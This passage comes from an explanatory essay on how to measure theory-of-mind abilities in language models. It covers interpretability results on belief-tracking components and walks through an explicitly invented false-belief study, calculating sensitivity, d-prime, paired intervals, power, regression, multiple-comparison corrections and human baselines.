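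One component stored the colour. When it was trained to control the answer about Anna's belief, it controlled the answer about reality almost as well, with 87% to 95% of its full effect in the main models from three families. A component that stored "what Anna believes" shouldn't have controlled the answer about reality. A probe at the same word could perfectly distinguish whether the colour came from the belief or from reality, but the component that controlled the answer didn't depend on that information.

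A different component, at the end of the question, selects which colour the model reports. To isolate it, Steele and colleagues copied activations from a text about another object in another colour. In all the test cases, the model then switched its answer between the two colours in its own text. If the copied activations had contained a colour, the model should have answered with that colour. Separate components made the selection for belief and for reality, and using the wrong one had little effect.

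The components were then removed to check that the models normally rely on them. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on questions about belief fell from 95.6% to 0%, and accuracy on questions about reality fell from 100% to 2.2%. Removing a random component of the same size made almost no difference.

They also tested beliefs that the model had to infer. Two characters paint a cup in turn, an observer sees only one of them, and the model has to say what colour the observer thinks the cup is. Changing which painter the observer saw changed the answer in about 99% of cases. The component that stored stated beliefs also controlled these inferred beliefs, with 74% to 97% of its full effect in models without instruction training. This is direct evidence that models handle stated and inferred beliefs partly through the same mechanism.

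That mechanism may not be specific to minds. A companion study, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), found that a component trained on one kind of context also worked for others, including beliefs, fiction, the past and hypothetical situations. This result resembles that of a child who does equally well on tests about false beliefs and outdated photographs. But the companion study used smaller models, including Qwen2.5-3B, which had not reliably inferred beliefs from what a character saw. A larger model might have a more specialised mechanism.

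The main study covered models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, short template sentences and one-word answers about colours or materials. It didn't test predictions of what a character would do. Removing the belief component and then testing those predictions would connect the study to the dispute over whether one ability lies behind the scores. If a model could no longer answer questions about what Anna thinks but still predicted correctly which cup she would reach for, its two kinds of answer would have different sources.

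Interventions can also explain wrong answers. The study of nested beliefs blocked two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, from using one paragraph of a story at a time. Many of their wrong answers would have been right for a question with fewer layers of belief. In 81% of these cases for Gemma and 90% for Qwen3, the paragraph that settled the simpler question mattered most, and hiding the paragraph needed for the full question had almost no effect. The models had understood enough of the story to answer only the simpler question.

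### Whether a single theory is necessary

Muchovej and colleagues want a system to have a coherent causal model because that would give people a reason to trust it in unfamiliar situations. A system that relies on a collection of habits can match human answers on every published test and then fail when costs are given in minutes instead of steps. On this view, passing more tests of familiar kinds adds little reason to trust a system in unfamiliar situations.

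Others require only that the behaviour be reliable. Riemer and colleagues judge functional theory of mind by how well an agent adapts to its partner, whatever produces the adaptation. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, similarly test a model's own beliefs by estimating a single degree of belief from some of its answers and checking whether that number predicts the rest. They find that, by this standard, highly capable models are usefully described as having beliefs. People may not meet the stricter standard either, since nobody has shown that people's predictions about fruit and films come from one consistent model.

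The two sides disagree mainly about how far test results generalize. Testing a model on a representative sample of the situations it will face is enough to measure its reliability in them. For situations unlike any in the sample, evidence of a shared mechanism gives some reason to expect good behaviour but doesn't guarantee it, because a model can apply a mistaken theory consistently.

Smolin and Wilder's approach could be adapted to test beliefs that a model attributes to others. A tester would use some of the model's answers to estimate how strongly it attributes to Sally the belief that the marble is in the basket, and then use that estimate to predict its other answers about where she will look, whether she will be surprised, and what she would tell a friend who asked. This requires no access to activations. If a single estimate for each story predicted all these answers across many stories,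 including new kinds of story, it would be hard to argue that the model had only a separate habit for each kind of question.

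## A worked study design with numbers

This section works through an invented study of whether a chatbot keeps track of what the characters in a story know. All the study's data are invented too. Results from real studies appear with their authors' names.

The tester writes 200 story families and audits them for shortcuts. In each family, a character leaves an object and somebody moves it. The character misses the move in the false-belief version and sees it in the true-belief version. For a random half of the families, the tester asks where the character "thinks" the object is, and for the other half, where she "will look" for it. The model answers each version once, in a fresh session.

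It names the original place in 180 of the 200 false-belief versions (90%) and 80 of the 200 true-belief versions (40%).

### Accuracy, sensitivity and bias

The original place is the right answer only when the belief is false, so the model is right on 90% of the false-belief versions and 60% of the true-belief versions, for an average accuracy of 75%.

Sensitivity is the change in the model's answers when only the character's knowledge changes. If $H$ is the share of false-belief versions in which the model names the original place, and $F$ is the same share for true-belief versions, then

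$$S = H - F = 0.90 - 0.40 = 0.50$$

A model that always names the original place scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. With $n$ families, and treating all the answers as independent, the 95% interval is

$$S \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{H(1-H)+F(1-F)}{n}} = 0.50 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.09+0.24}{200}} \approx 0.50 \pm 0.08$$

or about 0.42 to 0.58. The model's answers clearly depend on what the character saw.

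With equal numbers of both versions, accuracy is $(1+S)/2$, so sensitivity gives the same information on a scale where chance is 0. Neither number shows whether the mistakes favour one answer. The model names the original place in 65% of all versions, although that answer is correct in only 50%, so it has a response bias towards the original place.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone, separates the two. In this case, it assumes that each story gives the model some amount of evidence that the character missed the move, and that the model names the original place when the evidence passes a threshold. The measure $d'$ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average evidence in the two kinds of story, in standard deviations. The criterion $c$ is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Stanislaw and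 Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain how to calculate both. The function $z$ turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve:

$$d' = z(H)-z(F) = 1.28-(-0.25)\approx 1.53$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)] = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1.28-0.25)\approx -0.51$$

The negative $c$ means the model needs little evidence to name the original place. An unbiased model with the same $d'$ would get about 78% of items right in both versions, so this model's lower accuracy of 75% is partly due to its threshold.

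A prompt can shift the threshold without improving a model's judgement. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) used $d'$ to measure how well 13 models' refusals separated unsafe requests from safe ones. All 13 refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering, while the effects on $d'$ were smaller and less consistent. A reminder that "people can miss things" might likewise raise a false-belief score by making the model more likely to choose the original place in every story.

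$d'$ is independent of bias only if the evidence is normally distributed with equal spread in both kinds of story. Stanislaw and Todorov note that yes-or-no answers alone can't test this, and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found unequal spreads in every model it examined. Testers should therefore publish $H$ and $F$ as well. A rate of 0% or 100% makes $d'$ infinite, so *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds 0.5 to the rate's numerator and 1 to its denominator.

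### Pairing by family

The interval above ignores the fact that the two versions of a story belong together. Counting families instead of answers shows more:

| | True belief: original place | True belief: current place |
|---|---|---|
| **False belief: original place** | 78 | 102 |
| **False belief: current place** | 2 | 18 |

The model gets both versions right in 102 families. In 96 families (78 + 18), it gives the same answer whatever the character saw.

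To compute a paired interval, the tester scores each family 1 if the answer changes in the right direction, 0 if it doesn't change and −1 if it changes in the wrong direction. The average is still 0.50 and the variance is 0.27, which gives an interval of 0.50 ± 0.07.

Pairing helps here because some families make the model more likely to choose the original place in both versions, perhaps because people usually keep the object there. This effect cancels out in the difference. If the families differed mainly in difficulty, the paired interval would be wider than the simple one but still more accurate.

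### The effect of the verb

| Question | Original place, false belief | Original place, true belief | Average | $S$ | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "thinks" | 94% | 50% | 72% | 0.44 | 1.55 |
| "will look" | 86% | 30% | 58% | 0.56 | 1.60 |

Using the word "thinks" raises the rate of original-place answers by 14 points (72 − 58), give or take 8. Researchers have found an effect in the same direction in real models.

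Sensitivity is also lower with "thinks", at 0.44 against 0.56. This difference is an interaction, meaning that the size of one effect depends on another condition. It is 0.12 ± 0.16, so it could be chance. It also almost disappears in $d'$, where the two verbs differ by 0.05.

The scales give different results because percentages cannot exceed 100. With "will look", the model names the original place in 86% of false-belief stories, so "thinks" can add at most 14 points, but it can add up to 70 in the true-belief stories. A single shift of the threshold can produce both rows of the table. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* explains this problem for human judgements of truth, where an interaction in percentages can disappear after a standard transformation. The tester should therefore choose the scale before seeing the data, and distrust an interaction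 that appears on only one scale.

### The non-mental control and the sample size

Each family also has a photograph version. Someone photographs the object before or after it is moved, and the model is asked where the object is in the picture. The model gives the original place for 85% of the outdated photographs and 40% of the up-to-date ones, a sensitivity of 0.45. Researchers disagree about what such controls isolate, but clearly higher sensitivity for beliefs than for photographs would at least be a reason to look for an ability specific to reasoning about minds.

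The difference in sensitivity is $0.50 - 0.45 = 0.05$. Its uncertainty combines the uncertainty of all four percentages:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.09+0.24+0.1275+0.24}{200}} \approx 0.12$$

The interval runs from −0.07 to 0.17, so the study can't show an effect specific to minds, nor can it show that beliefs and photographs are equivalent. To claim equivalence, the tester would have to decide beforehand which differences are too small to matter, such as those under 0.10, and the whole interval would have to fall between −0.10 and 0.10. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such equivalence tests. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference it finds must be a false alarm.

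The tester could have predicted this outcome. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference $\delta$. With one answer per version, it becomes

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,v}{\delta^2}$$

Here $v$ is the variance that each family contributes, which is 0.6975, the sum of the four terms under the square root above. For a 5% risk of a false alarm, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the study's power), $z_\beta$ is 0.84. So

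$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.6975}{0.05^2}\approx 2{,}190 \text{ families}$$

With about 1,070 families, the study would detect a true difference of 0.05 only half the time. Solving the formula for $\delta$ shows that with 200 families, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.17 or more.

Pairing may reduce the number of families needed, because the difference within each family varies less if families that are easy for beliefs are also easy for photographs. Halving $v$ would halve the requirement to about 1,100. Running the 8,760 prompts for 2,190 families (four versions each) costs little, but writing 2,190 different stories is hard, and using a program to change the names in 200 plots wouldn't produce that many independent families.

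### What the action scores locate

In the action versions, the model plays a friend who can warn one of two people. Only one of them has missed a change, so a random guess is right half the time. The model chooses correctly in 95% of the 200 families when the prompt states what each person believes, and in 70% when it has to infer those beliefs.

The five points lost even when the beliefs are stated come from errors in choosing the action or following the format. The further drop of 25 points (give or take 7) comes from having to infer the beliefs and realise, unprompted, that they matter.

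The question scores help to separate these two. Suppose the model infers the relevant belief correctly 75% of the time, as it does when asked, and then acts on whatever it has inferred as reliably as on a stated belief. It will sometimes also choose the right person by making two mistakes that cancel out. Its expected action score is

$$0.75\times 0.95 + 0.25\times 0.05 = 0.725$$

The observed 70% is well within the margin of error, so poor inference is enough to explain the low action score. The tester has no evidence that the model knows what people believe but fails to use that knowledge. A score of 55% would have been such evidence. The calculation is rough because the question and action versions may differ in difficulty.

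If the model can also choose to say nothing, the tester can use $d'$ and $c$ again. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) counts acting when the model should as a hit and acting when it shouldn't as a false alarm. The two measures distinguish a model that recognises when a warning is needed from one that warns everybody.

### Repeated answers and regression

A model may answer "box" in seven sessions out of ten, which a single session would not show. Asking ten times and averaging the answers removes much of this randomness, though not the differences between stories. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of real models and found that randomness in the answers usually added more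 noise than the choice of questions, so averaging is often worthwhile.

Setting the temperature to zero isn't a good substitute. The model then always gives its most probable answer, so a story with a 51% chance of "box" counts the same as one with a 99% chance. Miller shows that this can increase the variation between questions.

Ten answers to one story count as one story because the answers are related. Treating them as independent makes the error bars too small, by a factor of about three on one reading test that Miller analysed. Prompt wording adds further uncertainty, and so does the choice of model when a language model marks the answers. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that ignoring these two sources made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in tests of safety and ideology.

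Mixed-effects logistic regression can handle all of this in one analysis. It predicts the log-odds that the model names the original place:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{original})}{1-P(\text{original})}=\beta_0+\beta_K K+\beta_V V+\beta_{KV}KV+u_f+w_f K$$

$K$ is ½ for a false belief and −½ for a true one, and $V$ is ½ for "thinks" and −½ for "will look". The term $u_f$ lets the tendency to answer with the original place differ for each family $f$, and $w_f$ lets sensitivity differ between families. Estimating both terms well requires repeated answers.

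Fitting the invented data without the family terms gives $\beta_K = 2.71$, $\beta_V = 0.89$ and $\beta_{KV} = 0.09$. A false belief multiplies the odds of the original-place answer by about 15, and "thinks" multiplies them by about 2.4. The interaction is close to zero, as it was with $d'$.

The regression is easier to interpret when it predicts which place the model answers with, rather than whether the answer is correct. Kouwenhoven and colleagues predicted correctness and reported a strong interaction between the verb and the character's knowledge. The invented data would also show this interaction, because "thinks" raises false-belief accuracy from 86% to 94% and lowers true-belief accuracy from 70% to 50%. When the regression predicts the place, the same pattern appears as a simple shift towards one answer.

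### Several tests and fixed predictions

A tester who makes 41 independent comparisons with no real effects has an 88% chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level. Trott and colleagues tested 41 models, so they used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sorts the $p$-values from smallest to largest. With five tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/5, the next below 0.05/4, and so on. Once a $p$-value misses its threshold, that test and all the remaining ones count as non-significant.

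| Comparison | Estimate | $p$ | Threshold | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False against true belief | 0.50 ± 0.08 | < 0.0001 | 0.010 | yes |
| Action, belief stated against inferred | 0.25 ± 0.07 | < 0.0001 | 0.0125 | yes |
| "Thinks" against "will look" | 0.14 ± 0.08 | 0.0005 | 0.017 | yes |
| Sensitivity, "thinks" against "will look" | −0.12 ± 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.025 | no |
| Sensitivity, belief against photograph | 0.05 ± 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.050 | no |

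The correction works only if the tester counts every comparison, including those that found no effect. The tester should therefore publish the five predictions, the stories, prompts, model version, number of repeats, scoring rules and reasons for excluding data before running the model. The tester can still run further analyses if they are labelled as exploratory. Hou and colleagues, for example, say that they chose one key measure for each task after seeing initial results.

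### Human baselines and EPITOME

A sensitivity of 0.50 is hard to judge without knowing what people would score on the same stories. *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory* (Jones, Trott and Bergen, 2024) is a good template for such a comparison. It introduced EPITOME, a set of six tests covering false beliefs, nested beliefs, emotions in a short story, non-literal remarks, indirect requests, and what "some" implies when the speaker hasn't checked everything. Jones and colleagues gave the same materials to people and a 2022 version of GPT-3, and preregistered their analyses for four of the six tests.

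GPT-3 scored higher than 73% of individual people on the emotion questions. Among people who understood the story's plain facts as well as it did, it scored in the middle, so its advantage may have come from reading comprehension. It scored at the 16th percentile on questions about nested beliefs. Its accuracy on these questions fell to chance beyond five levels of nesting, but it stayed above chance on control questions with the same nesting and no mental states.

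The test of indirect requests shows why accuracy isn't enough. In each story, someone makes a remark such as "it's cold in here" when the heater is broken. People were less likely to take the remark as a request if the speaker knew the heater was broken. GPT-3 called every remark a request, which gave it 50% accuracy and a sensitivity of 0. People got only 62% right, and the difference was not statistically significant. A tester who compared only accuracy might have concluded that GPT-3 performed like a person.

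Jones and colleagues also tested whether the character's knowledge still helped to predict people's answers after accounting for GPT-3's probabilities, as Trott and colleagues later did with their 41 models. On the false-belief stories, the test statistic for knowledge was 31.7 without GPT-3's probabilities and 30.4 with them, so the model accounted for almost none of the effect. In all four tests where the researchers could check, mental states had some effect on people's answers that GPT-3's probabilities did not explain.

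In the invented study, 200 people could each read one version of each of 20 families, which would give ten human answers for each of the 400 belief versions. Percentiles based on so few stories per person can mislead. If everyone had a true accuracy of 85%, about 7% of people would still score below 75% on 20 stories by chance. The model, which scored 75%, would appear to outperform them even though their true accuracy would be 85%.

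The tester should also compare people and the model condition by condition, because both can show an effect in the same direction while their error rates differ widely. In one of the memory tasks that Hou and colleagues gave to 54 open models, the subject reports when a letter matches the one two steps back. Both people and models gave more false alarms for letters that had appeared at a nearby position. But the models also gave false alarms on 33% of ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people.

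### From results to claims

The last two rows use the distinction that Hu and colleagues draw between matching people's behaviour and matching their computation.

| Result | Permitted claim |
|---|---|
| High false-belief score, no true-belief versions | The model gives the expected answer to this kind of story |
| Sensitivity near 0, with a narrow interval | The model's answers to these items don't depend on what the character knows |
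| Sensitivity clearly above 0 with both verbs and in several formats | The model's answers depend on what the character knows |
| Same sensitivity for beliefs and photographs, within a limit fixed in advance | The model tracks outdated records; the test shows nothing specific to minds |
| Higher sensitivity for beliefs than for equally hard photographs | Something favours beliefs, which may be familiarity with such stories |
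| Interval for that difference includes both 0 and differences that matter | None about minds in particular (the invented study) |
| Good actions when beliefs are stated; inferred-belief score about as low as the question score predicts | Inferring the belief is the weak step |
| Inferred-belief score well below that prediction | The model often fails to use beliefs it can report |
| Answers and errors match people's in each condition | The model matches human behaviour on this kind of item |
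| One account of the model's reasoning predicts its answers to new kinds of story, and interventions inside the model support it | There is evidence about the computation; comparing it with people's requires similar evidence from people |

A reviewer can check most of this from a published paper:

1. Look for the true-belief results, and calculate $H$, $F$ and $S$ from them.
2. Count independent story families, not prompts or repeated answers.
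3. When the paper says that two conditions differ, look for an interval on the difference. One significant result and one non-significant result don't prove a difference.
4. When it reports no difference, calculate the smallest difference the study could have detected.
5. Check whether people answered the same items, and how many participants the researchers excluded.
6. Find out which predictions came before the data, and how many comparisons the researchers made.
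7. Note the model version, the date, the prompt and whether reasoning was switched on.
8. Compare the wording of the conclusion with the table above.
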